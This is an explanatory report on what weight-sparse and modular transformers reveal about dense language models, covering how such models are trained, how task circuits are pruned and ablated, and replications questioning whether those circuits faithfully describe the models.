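# What Interpretable Sparse or Modular Models Can and Cannot Tell Us About Dense Frontier Models

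## What are sparse and modular models, and why use them to study dense ones?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but training sets the network's internal numbers, and nobody writes down what they do. A large language model has billions of these numbers, and researchers try to work out the network's method from them. This is hard in ordinary language models, partly because almost every unit in one layer connects to almost every unit in the next.

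Some researchers have therefore trained networks that are easier to interpret. They force most connections to zero, or penalise long connections, and look for the mechanism behind a single behaviour. The mechanisms they find are often small enough to draw on one page. But commercial systems do not run on such networks, and it is still unclear whether a mechanism found in one of them also operates in an ordinary dense model that does the same task.

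### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. A small task from OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) helps introduce a transformer's parts. A model trained on Python code has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it: a double quote for `"hello`, a single one for `'hello`.

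*Weights* are numbers set during training that give the strength of each connection. *Activations* are the numbers that the network computes for a particular input. A *neuron* multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 0.5 and −3, and its function replaces negative sums with zero. Inputs of 2 and 0 give an activation of 1. With the same weights, inputs of 2 and 1 give a sum of −2 and so an activation of 0. Neurons are grouped into blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. In OpenAI's example, one neuron detects both single and double quotation marks, and another distinguishes between them.

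An *attention head* moves information between tokens. It computes a "query" at the current token and a "key" and a "value" at each token so far. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies. In the string task, a head at the end of the string picks out the opening quotation mark and copies the mark's type forward.

The *residual stream* is the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and uses to pass information between its parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes one layer's update in two steps. If h is the stream entering the layer, the attention heads update it to h′ = h + Attention(h), and the MLP then updates it to h′ + MLP(h′). Each part only adds to the stream, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the token's starting values and everything earlier parts have added.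 In the string task, a neuron in the first layer writes the type of quotation mark into one entry of the list (a "residual channel"), and an attention head in a later layer reads it.

The two neurons, the head and the connections between them form a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. A *circuit motif* is a pattern of computation that recurs in different networks, such as "find the earlier mark and copy its type".

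### What makes dense models hard to read

Neurons in dense language models often respond to things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (internal representations of concepts) than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. One neuron then helps represent several features. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to seemingly unrelated things even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

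The hypothesis drew heavier criticism in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence, including an image-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and that most neurons are legible even in very large models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. More careful evidence points the same way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In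 both cases it adds the token "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that a dense model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network.

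If dense neurons are this readable, a sparse stand-in is less useful, but it still has something to offer because a circuit consists of connections as well as units. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even with a perfect list of features, some apparent connections between them would serve no useful function.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights one at a time. They set a single weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing where this happened. Then they restored the weight only where the rule held. A weight passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On fresh text, 15%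 and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. The cleanest comparison is 9.6% against 1.5%, since those two models share an architecture and a training corpus. Most of the sampled weights failed even in the sparse models, so these models are readable only relative to dense ones.

### Kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" has several meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

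*Weight sparsity* means that most weights are exactly zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper behind the string example, describes transformers trained with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. A dense layer connecting 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons has a million connections. At that level of sparsity, it would have a thousand, or an average of one per neuron.

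*Activation sparsity* means that few neurons or features are active on a given input. If 250 of the 1,000 neurons are active on one token, all million weights may still be nonzero, and a different 250 neurons may be active on the next token. Gao and colleagues also impose mild activation sparsity, with 1 in 4 activations nonzero.

Activation sparsity alone may not stop neurons from mixing several features. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier design, the softmax linear unit, in which a layer's strongest inputs suppress the weaker ones. It multiplies each neuron's input by that input's share in a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into proportions and strongly favours the largest. Inputs of 4 and 1 become roughly 3.8 and 0.05. With this design, more neurons each represented a single concept. But the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of features at low strength, which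 a later rescaling step could amplify again.

*Mixture-of-experts* models contain many MLP blocks, called "experts", and send each token to only a few of them. This saves computation, but nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class these models as weight-dense. Some large production models, including DeepSeek-V3, have this design and therefore count as dense in this report.

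*Locality training* limits where connections run. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced it under the name brain-inspired modular training. They gave every neuron a position in space and added a cost to the training objective:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum over connections of length × |weight|)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar but simpler penalty applies to the neurons' bias terms. Periodically, the procedure also swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, if that shortens the wiring. A swap doesn't change the network's output. If every connection had the same length, the wiring penalty would reduce to a standard penalty on the size of the weights, which favours few connections regardless of where they are.

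In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a network learned two formulas at once, y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. The formulas share no variables, and the trained network split into two separate modules, one for each formula. Its prediction error was 0.0074, somewhat higher than an ordinary network's 0.0058. The penalty only shrinks unwanted weights, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to exactly zero. Liu and colleagues note that their diagrams include every weight and look sparse because the thinnest lines are invisible.

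### From a circuit to a dense model in two steps

Weight-sparse models need far more compute to train and run than dense models of the same ability, so nobody proposes to replace frontier models with them. They can only help us study frontier models indirectly, and the argument for using them this way has two steps.

1. *From the circuit to the sparse model.* Researchers extract a small circuit that can do the task. They conclude that the intact sparse model does the task in that way.
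2. *From the sparse model to the dense model.* They conclude that a dense model which does the same task uses the same mechanism, or one that is relevantly similar.

Either step can fail even if the other holds, so confidence in the final conclusion cannot exceed confidence in the weaker step. To extract a circuit, Gao and colleagues freeze every component outside it at its average activation. A circuit that still closes strings under those conditions shows one way the parts can do the job, but the intact model might also use other parts. Even a perfect account of how the sparse model closes strings would not establish how a dense model does.

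Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give the general form of the second step for small and large models. If one could show that a small model and a large one share an interpretation, analysing the small one would be enough. Showing this is the difficult part, and it depends on what counts as sharing an interpretation.

### Four ways for two models to be the same

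*Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) gives a simple example in which Ann and Bob each write a program for mergesort, which splits a list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Two other programs implement quicksort, which picks one item, separates the smaller items from the larger, and repeats the process on each group. Given 3, 1, 2, all four programs return 1, 2, 3. They also return the same result as each other for every other list, so we can't distinguish them by testing their final output.

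For neural networks it helps to distinguish four claims:

- **Same behaviour.** The models give the same outputs for the same inputs. Mergesort and quicksort pass this test.
- **Same abstract algorithm.** The models go through the same steps at some stated level of description. Ann's and Bob's programs pass, even if Ann's variables have different names and her code is twice as long. Mergesort and quicksort fail.
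- **Same features.** The models represent the same intermediate quantities, such as "this string opened with a double quote", whichever neurons carry them.
- **Same components.** Corresponding neurons, heads and connections do corresponding jobs. Numbering is irrelevant, since one can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing what the network computes.

The claims do not fall into a simple order of strength. Two models might share a feature, such as how deeply a list is nested, but compute it with different algorithms, one by counting brackets and the other from the indentation. Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction when they discuss universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks converge. The weak form, which they find better supported, is that networks learn the same algorithms or computational patterns, possibly in different internal representations. The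 strong form is that the representations converge too.

"Same algorithm" is the hardest of the four to define. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise definition captures the ordinary notion. Their example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder, and another subtracts repeatedly. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two, and the difference disappears on a machine so simple that the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction. So the claim that a sparse and a dense model share an algorithm means little without a specified level of detail.

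The notion is still useful. Sun and Toneva built transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of their six designs sort the numbers and check the result, while two look for duplicates. They made 100 variants of each design, and all 600 models scored above 96%. They then compared the models' internal activations, using a score that approaches 1 when two designs are indistinguishable. Pairs of different sorting designs averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting design and a duplicate-finding design averaged 0.01. Comparing activations therefore revealed a difference that was not apparent from the models' behaviour.

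### Two readings of a sparse circuit

Gao and colleagues think it plausible that transformers learn universal circuit motifs, which appear in sparse and dense models alike. If so, weight sparsity removes clutter from a pattern that dense models also learn. This is not far-fetched, since both kinds of model learn to predict the same sort of text with much the same architecture, and a task like closing a string does not obviously leave room for many methods. Any method has to carry the type of the opening quotation mark to the end of the string. The idea requires only that the models share an abstract algorithm at a fairly coarse level, not that their components match. OpenAI hopes that a catalogue of motifs would help researchers target their investigations of frontier models. They could then check for each motif directly in those models, so the sparse circuit would not have to serve as proof.

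On the other reading, the circuit shows how a network solves the task when connections are scarce. Gao and colleagues describe the constraint as discouraging a model from spreading a concept over several channels or using more neurons than it needs. A dense model doesn't have this constraint, so it could produce the same closing quote by adding up dozens of weak cues where the sparse model relies on one clean signal. Even ordinary dense models differ from one another. Sun and Toneva cite earlier work in which two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, use different circuits to work out who receives the drink in a sentence about John and Mary. A severe constraint on the weights is a further reason to expect sparse and dense models to use different circuits.

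Both readings predict that the sparse circuits will be strikingly simple, so their simplicity doesn't favour either one. Similar behaviour doesn't either, because different algorithms can produce the same output, as mergesort and quicksort do when they sort a list. This limits the support for shared motifs that Gao and colleagues draw from their observation that largely the same tokens are easy or hard for sparse and dense models to predict. To tell the readings apart, researchers have to look inside the dense model as well.

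## How is a weight-sparse transformer trained, and what circuits does it learn?

Gao and colleagues (2025 preprint, presented at ICML 2026) first train a transformer whose weights are almost all zero, then prune it separately for each task to obtain a circuit. Their choices at both stages affect what the circuit looks like, so a comparison with dense models has to take those choices into account.

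### Training with few connections

The model follows the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Most versions have eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. The model trains on Python code. As in ordinary training, an optimiser adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the *pretraining loss*. For one token, this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token.

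Unlike in ordinary training, after each step Gao and colleagues keep only the largest entries of every weight matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, which are currently 0.50, −0.02, 0 and 0. The optimiser changes them to 0.50, −0.01, 0.02 and 0. The procedure then keeps 0.50 and 0.02 and sets the second weight to zero. A zero weight can become nonzero again because the optimiser still computes an update for it. Training therefore determines which connections exist and how strong they are, but not how many each matrix has, since every matrix keeps the same fraction.

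Every sparse model starts out dense. Over the first half of training, the permitted number of nonzero weights, written L₀, falls linearly to its final value. In the largest and sparsest models, this takes 80% of training instead. As L₀ falls, the optimiser's step size grows in proportion to 1/√L₀, so a hundredfold drop in L₀ makes the steps ten times larger. Without this adjustment, lowering L₀ gradually brought no benefit. A bug also made the biases and the token embeddings (each token's starting values) turn sparse much more abruptly than the other weights. Gao and colleagues left the bug in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse.

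During training, each neuron and attention channel keeps at least four nonzero weights so that fewer of them become permanently inactive, although Gao and colleagues suspect that this also preserves some useless ones. At many points inside the attention and MLP blocks, the model also keeps only the activations with the largest absolute values, which imposes the 1-in-4 activation sparsity. This limits what each block reads from the residual stream and writes to it, but the stream can still hold many nonzero values.

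Other researchers have used the recipe with much less sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies it to models that predict proof steps in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with 25% to 90% of the weights at zero. The sparsest of these models has 1 nonzero weight in 10, a hundred times the share in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so results from "weight-sparse models" can concern very different networks.

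### Design choices other than sparsity

Gao and colleagues' models also differ from ordinary dense language models in ways unrelated to the number of weights. The largest addition is a *bigram table*, which holds a score for every possible pair of adjacent tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, all of which can be nonzero. The model looks up the current token and adds its row of scores directly to the output, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. The part of a task that the table handles will therefore not show up in a sparse circuit, even though an ordinary model has no such table and must store this information in its weights.

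Most of the models also lack positional embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text. Leaving them out made little difference to the loss, but the models still need information about token order. Gao and colleagues found attention key channels whose activations grow steadily through the text, which makes a head attend more to recent tokens. A model with positional embeddings might not need such channels.

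Each attention head has only 16 dimensions. Gao and colleagues report, from informal observation, that small heads are more likely to have a single meaning, though they run less efficiently. Some models also have *attention sinks*. A head normally divides all of its attention among the tokens, and a sink is a learned constant that takes a share of it. When no token matches the query well, the sink takes most of the attention and the head copies almost nothing. The bracket-counting circuit described below depends on a sink.

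The training text is Python code that earlier OpenAI models generated, with 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to the full range of Python. Gao and colleagues hoped that the simple code would bring out interesting circuits in small models, but they did not test how much it mattered. Some of the circuits' tidiness may therefore come from the data rather than the sparsity.

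### Extracting a circuit for one task

A trained sparse model still has many more connections than any one task requires. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it chooses between read and write mode for a file based on the file's name. In another, it chooses between `in` and a colon, depending on whether the line began a `for` loop or a `while` loop.

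Pruning then looks for the smallest set of *nodes* that can do the task. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head's query, key or value, or a read from or write to a residual channel. An *edge* is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The simplest possible MLP circuit has three nodes (a read from one channel, a neuron, and a write to one channel) and the two edges that connect them.

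Each node gets a switch. Turning the switch off freezes the node at its average activation over the pretraining text, a method called *mean ablation*. Each switch has the same setting for every token and prompt, so the result is one circuit for the whole task. Gao and colleagues contrast this with methods that produce a separate circuit for each prompt.

The procedure learns the switches by minimising

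task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. Gao and colleagues start their search at c = 0.0001. At that price, a hundred extra nodes are worth keeping only if together they lower the task loss by more than 0.01.

Each on/off switch is controlled by a learned number between −1 and 1, and is on when the number is positive. A tiny change in the number usually leaves the switch where it was, so the optimiser would get no information about which way to move the number. Gao and colleagues therefore calculate the updates using the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve, while the switch itself stays strictly on or off.

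After training the switches, they adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss, normally 0.15. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, while an even split between the two answers would give 0.69. Before measuring the loss, they rescale and shift the circuit's output scores because pruned models are often badly calibrated, though they say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

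### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's, averaged over the tasks, across a range of target losses. They retuned the pruning for each combination of model and task, with 256 runs each time, so that the dense model wasn't pruned with settings that suited the sparse one. When they removed only a task's circuit from the sparse model, performance on that task collapsed.

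Circuit size here means the number of edges, which explains part of the gap between dense and sparse models. Pruning removes nodes but keeps every nonzero weight between the remaining ones. If ten residual channels feed ten neurons, a dense model's circuit has 100 edges, even if most of them barely matter, while a sparse model's circuit has only the few whose weights are still nonzero after training.

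Counting nodes avoids this problem, and Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, did so in a replication on models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, which involved matching pronouns to names. On a third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was less pronounced. Drori set pruned nodes to zero instead of their averages, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the advantage is real but varies with the task, and that 16 is not a general constant. (Drori's main criticism concerns the circuits' faithfulness, not their size.)

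### The trade-off between capability and circuit size

Gao and colleagues measure capability by pretraining loss and interpretability by circuit size. When the total number of parameters is fixed, lowering L₀ shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. The best available combinations of capability and interpretability form a curve, and changing L₀ moves a model along it.

Adding channels and neurons while keeping L₀ fixed shifts the whole curve, improving both capability and interpretability. The wider model has the same number of nonzero weights but more places to put them, so each neuron has fewer on average. For example, a million nonzero weights come to 100 per neuron when spread over 10,000 neurons, but only 25 when spread over 40,000.

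Gao and colleagues could not preserve interpretability in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a difficulty in their November 2026 survey. Training on more text is not a simple remedy, because it lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

The trade-off also depends on how interpretability is measured. Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values and measured how far performance dropped. A node that still works under this restriction is easier to explain, because one only has to say when it is on. Performance generally dropped less at a higher L₀, the reverse of the trend for circuit size, although the results were noisy. One possible reason is that when weights are scarcer, each connection has to carry more information in the strength of its signal.

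### The string-closing circuit

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues worked through three by hand. They chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each, removing leftover nodes and changing individual activations to test their descriptions. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the string-closing circuit comes from a model with 118 million parameters, counting the zeros, and the other two come from a model with 475 million. The smaller model is older, and its training differed somewhat from the published method.

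The complete circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the example input `('hello`, the bracket and the quotation mark form a single token.

1. The embedding of the opening token marks its type in the residual stream. OpenAI describes one channel for single quotes and another for double quotes.
2. The two neurons mentioned earlier are in the first MLP. The quote detector is positive for both kinds of quote, and the type classifier is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Each writes its result to a further residual channel.
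3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends most to the token with the largest key, which is the opening quote.
4. The head writes the copied value to a fifth channel. A positive value there raises the score of `")` and a negative value raises the score of `')`.

To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The softmax raises e to the power of each product of query and key, which gives about 148 for the quote and 1 for each of the others. The quote therefore gets 148/157, or 94%, of the attention. If the quote's value is −1 and the other tokens' values are 0, the head writes −0.94, and the model closes the string with a single quote.

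One way to reach the circuit's published totals of 12 nodes and nine edges is to count two reads, two neurons and two writes in the MLP, and two reads, a query, a key, a value and a write in the attention head. In this tally, each neuron has two incoming edges and one outgoing edge, for a total of six. The other three edges lead into the key, into the value, and from the value to the output. The query needs no incoming edge because it is constant.

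Gao and colleagues tested that last simplification on the full range of pretraining text. Fixing the query at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The constant therefore reproduces most, but not all, of what the query does.

The circuit is also fairly well separated from the rest of the model. Its two neurons, query-key channel and value channel have 41 edges, 9 of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that, with so few edges to follow, someone could find this mechanism without knowing the task in advance. On ordinary code, the fifth channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though they picked this example because it was clean.

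Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a less tidy example from the same behaviour, which shows that even a single weight's role can depend on context. One weight in a string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best rule for when this weight matters scored −0.98 (1 is perfect) if it used only the current token, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. The best rule that could also use the eight preceding tokens scored 0.83.

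### The bracket-counting circuit

In the bracket task, the model must close a flat list such as `[1, 2, 3` with one bracket and a nested list such as `[[1, 2], [3, 4` with two. The circuit does this by taking an average.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. A value channel in layer 2 adds these up, so it is active wherever a bracket opens. The attention head that contains this channel has a query close to zero and the same key at every token, so it attends evenly to all the text so far and outputs the average of the bracket signal. If each opening bracket counts as 1, then 20 tokens into the text, a flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.05 and a nested list with three gives 0.15. The head writes this average to a residual channel that Gao and colleagues label "list depth".

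The model still has to convert a continuous measure of list depth into a choice between two answers. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query and has a strong attention sink. Suppose the sink has a score of 5 and competes with a single token. The token gets about 5% of the attention if its score is 2, and about 95% if its score is 8. A moderate difference in depth can therefore cause a nearly all-or-nothing change in attention. The sink takes nearly all the attention in flat lists, while in nested lists the head writes a strong signal that produces the double bracket.

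An average is a poor substitute for a count because it shrinks as the text gets longer. This makes the sparse model fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues found the same weakness in dense models.

Gao and colleagues' diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because they edited the circuit. In the trained model, attention in layer 3 also writes to the list-depth channel and seems to amplify the signal from layer 2. They removed this contribution and scaled up the layer 2 signal to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, because it treats several nodes as one. To test whether the layer 3 contribution was redundant, they replaced it with a linear function of the layer 2 signal and measured the loss on ordinary code. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so the substitute recovered a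 little over 80% of the effect. This supports their view that layer 3 mostly amplifies the signal, but their diagram still simplifies the model's circuit, unlike the string diagram, which omits nothing.

### The variable-type circuit

In the third task, a Python variable called `current` starts as either an empty set or an empty string. When the name appears again further down, the model has to predict `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

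The token `set()` or `""`, just after the name, indicates the variable's type. When `current` appears again, the model has to find that token, but the token itself doesn't identify which variable it belongs to. The circuit solves this in two attention steps. First, a head in layer 4 copies the name `current` onto the `set()` or `""` token. Then a head in layer 6, using the name as both query and key, attends to that token and copies the type from it to the end of the text.

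This is a lookup, in which the model stores a value under a name and then retrieves it by that name. But the evidence for it is weaker than for the other circuits. Gao and colleagues inferred the algorithm by inspecting a circuit they call only partially interpretable. The variable also has the same name in every example, so this task cannot show whether the mechanism works for other names.

### How separate the circuits are

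The bracket and variable-type circuits are much harder to isolate than the string circuit. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the attention channels and neurons that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217. The variable-type circuit has seven attention channels with 100 edges between them. Gao and colleagues think the bracket circuit would probably be difficult to trace without examples of the task, and that the variable-type circuit may be too.

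Extra edges suggest that a component has other functions, and some nodes in these models do have several meanings. Gao and colleagues report that concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also serve other tasks, especially in circuits for harder tasks, though much less so than in dense models. Other nodes represent one quantity with more than two meaningful levels. For example, a node in the bracket task takes different values for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

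A simple label can also describe a neuron's activations accurately without explaining how the neuron produces them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that fires mainly on numbers in one of Gao and colleagues' models. "Detects digits" is an accurate summary of its activations, but their method found a separate rule for each of its nine nonzero input weights. Some of the weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit ones.

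Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why some mixing remains. A small amount of superposition across a few nodes may be an efficient way to compute, in which case sparser training would not remove it. Or the models may be too narrow, since their layers have thousands of dimensions while sparse autoencoders often have millions.

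## Do the extracted circuits describe the sparse model itself?

A pruned circuit shows one way to do a task, but showing that the intact model does it the same way requires further evidence. That evidence is fairly good for a few hand-checked circuits. However, a replication found that pruning can also produce misleading circuits, even when they are small and easy to read.

### The evidence for the published circuits

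Gao and colleagues rely mainly on the two tests described earlier. The circuit still does the task when every other node is set to its average activation, and the model does badly without the circuit. So the circuit is sufficient under those conditions, and the model needs at least part of it.

Neither test establishes what the nodes do in the intact model. Suppose a model has two routes to the right closing quote and adds their results together. A circuit that includes only one route could pass both tests while leaving out the other. It could pass the first if half the signal is enough to pick the right answer, and the second if the model does much worse with half its signal missing.

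Predictions about new inputs provide stronger evidence. The bracket-counting circuit averages an opening-bracket signal over the text, so a stray bracket earlier in the file should raise the average. When Gao and colleagues put unmatched brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the model wrongly closed the list with two brackets. The averaging mechanism also predicts the failure on long nested lists described earlier. The team confirmed this in the unpruned model, where the failures tracked the strength of the list-depth channel. If the circuit were just an artifact of pruning, it would be unlikely to predict such unusual mistakes.

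### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Researchers state a hypothesis about which parts of the network compute which quantities, then swap activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis implies the swap should make no difference. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

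In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second, and part D checks whether either condition holds. The third number and a further part, C, are irrelevant. This permits two kinds of swap:

- **Between equivalent inputs.** The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other.
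- **Of anything irrelevant.** C's activation can come from any input at all.

The procedure makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows in a single run. For the string-closing circuit, the type classifier's activation on one single-quoted string should be interchangeable with its activation on another. The activation of a neuron outside the circuit should be replaceable with that neuron's activation on unrelated code.

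Gao and colleagues report that swaps between equivalent inputs work for some tasks but not all. For irrelevant nodes, they replace the activation with its average (mean ablation), which is a weaker test than a swap. Suppose a node outside the circuit has an activation of 2 on half the training text and −2 on the other half. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0, so the node has no effect on later layers. A random swap sets it to 2 or −2. Suppose also that these values disturb the circuit, and that the intact model uses another node to cancel the disturbance. A random swap would then show that the circuit diagram is incomplete, but mean ablation would not. In early experiments, they found random swaps much harder to pass than mean ablation.

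Circuits from dense models struggle with this test too. Redwood Research applied it to a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, using a scale on which 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled answers. Redwood's full hypothesis scored 72%. Redwood also tested a standard explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The simple version scored 35%, and a more detailed one scored 86%. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the research, wrote in a later review that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy examples. Failing the test is not unique to sparse circuits, but it still means that their diagrams leave something out.

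### Mean ablation and zero ablation

Redwood Research objects to mean ablation mainly because it puts the network into states that don't occur in normal use. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes. Even then, they argue, unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation should rarely make a circuit look better than it is.

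That would be a good defence if the circuit had been chosen before the test. But pruning searches a huge number of possible circuits and keeps one that performs well under ablation. Even if unusual activations rarely help, the search can find the rare combinations that do. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) raises a similar concern, that pruning with mean or zero ablation might learn a new solution instead of uncovering the model's own. It recommends replacing activations with those from a prompt that changes the crucial information, such as the gender of a pronoun.

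Gao and colleagues tried this kind of replacement and found that it missed parts of the mechanism. In one version of the variable-type task, the two prompts in each pair differ only in the variable's type, so swapping activations between them leaves the variable's name unchanged. A circuit can therefore omit the step that copies the name and still score well, although the model needs that step to find the variable's type.

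Zero ablation sets each removed node to 0, while mean ablation sets it to its average activation. If a node's activation is always close to 5, later layers may depend on it as a constant, which mean ablation keeps and zero ablation removes. The text used for the average also matters. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* explains that the choice of ablation determines which task the circuit has to do. An average over prompts that all end just before a name can contain the information that a name comes next, whereas with zero ablation the circuit has to compute this. Gao and colleagues average over general training text, so their circuits get little of this information from the average.

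### A replication with simple stories

The replication mentioned earlier (Drori, February 2026) used two-layer models and 2 billion tokens of simple English stories. The dense model's residual stream has 128 channels, while those of the three sparse models have 1,024 to 4,096. Between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of the sparse models' weights are nonzero.

In the first task, the model predicts a pronoun that matches a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". The second task has two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and the pronoun must match the first name. In the third, the model chooses between a question mark and a full stop. Drori switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter on the post was surprised, having generally found the opposite.

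Drori then looked for signs that the circuits misrepresented the models, and found four.

Drori turned the first task into nonsense by making "is" the right continuation after a male name and "when" the right one after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for the "right" word. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring because it means the nonsense circuit was harder to find. The nonsense circuit may also contain some genuine parts, since the model really does distinguish male from female names. But the complete path from a male name to "is" serves no purpose in the intact model. A circuit of a few dozen nodes can therefore do a task well without being a mechanism that the model uses.

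In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head, which in the intact model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so its version of the head attends equally to all the tokens. The circuit still works because its value nodes are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so an even average carries little except the name's gender. Finding the name is a crucial part of what the head does in the intact model, but a reader of the circuit diagram would conclude that the model doesn't need to find it.

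Some nodes have different roles in the pruned circuit and the intact model. After pruning, one node in a question-mark circuit is active on questions and close to zero on other sentences. In the intact model, its activation at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question. A node in a two-name circuit tracks the gender of the first name after pruning, but in the intact model its activation at the last token does not depend on that name. A third node is negative on female names after pruning and positive on male names before it. This node might help to tell the genders apart in both cases, with its activation shifted by a constant. A constant shift can't explain the first two examples, because the information each node appears to carry after pruning is absent from its activation in the intact model.

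**Failure on new prompts.** For the two-name task, Drori pruned only on prompts whose names had opposite genders. On these prompts, both matching the first name's gender and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender give the correct pronoun. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. In "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

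The intact 3,072-channel model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they followed the second rule. The 100 runs shared one set of tuned pruning settings, so they are not fully independent, and the proportion of bad circuits may not be typical.

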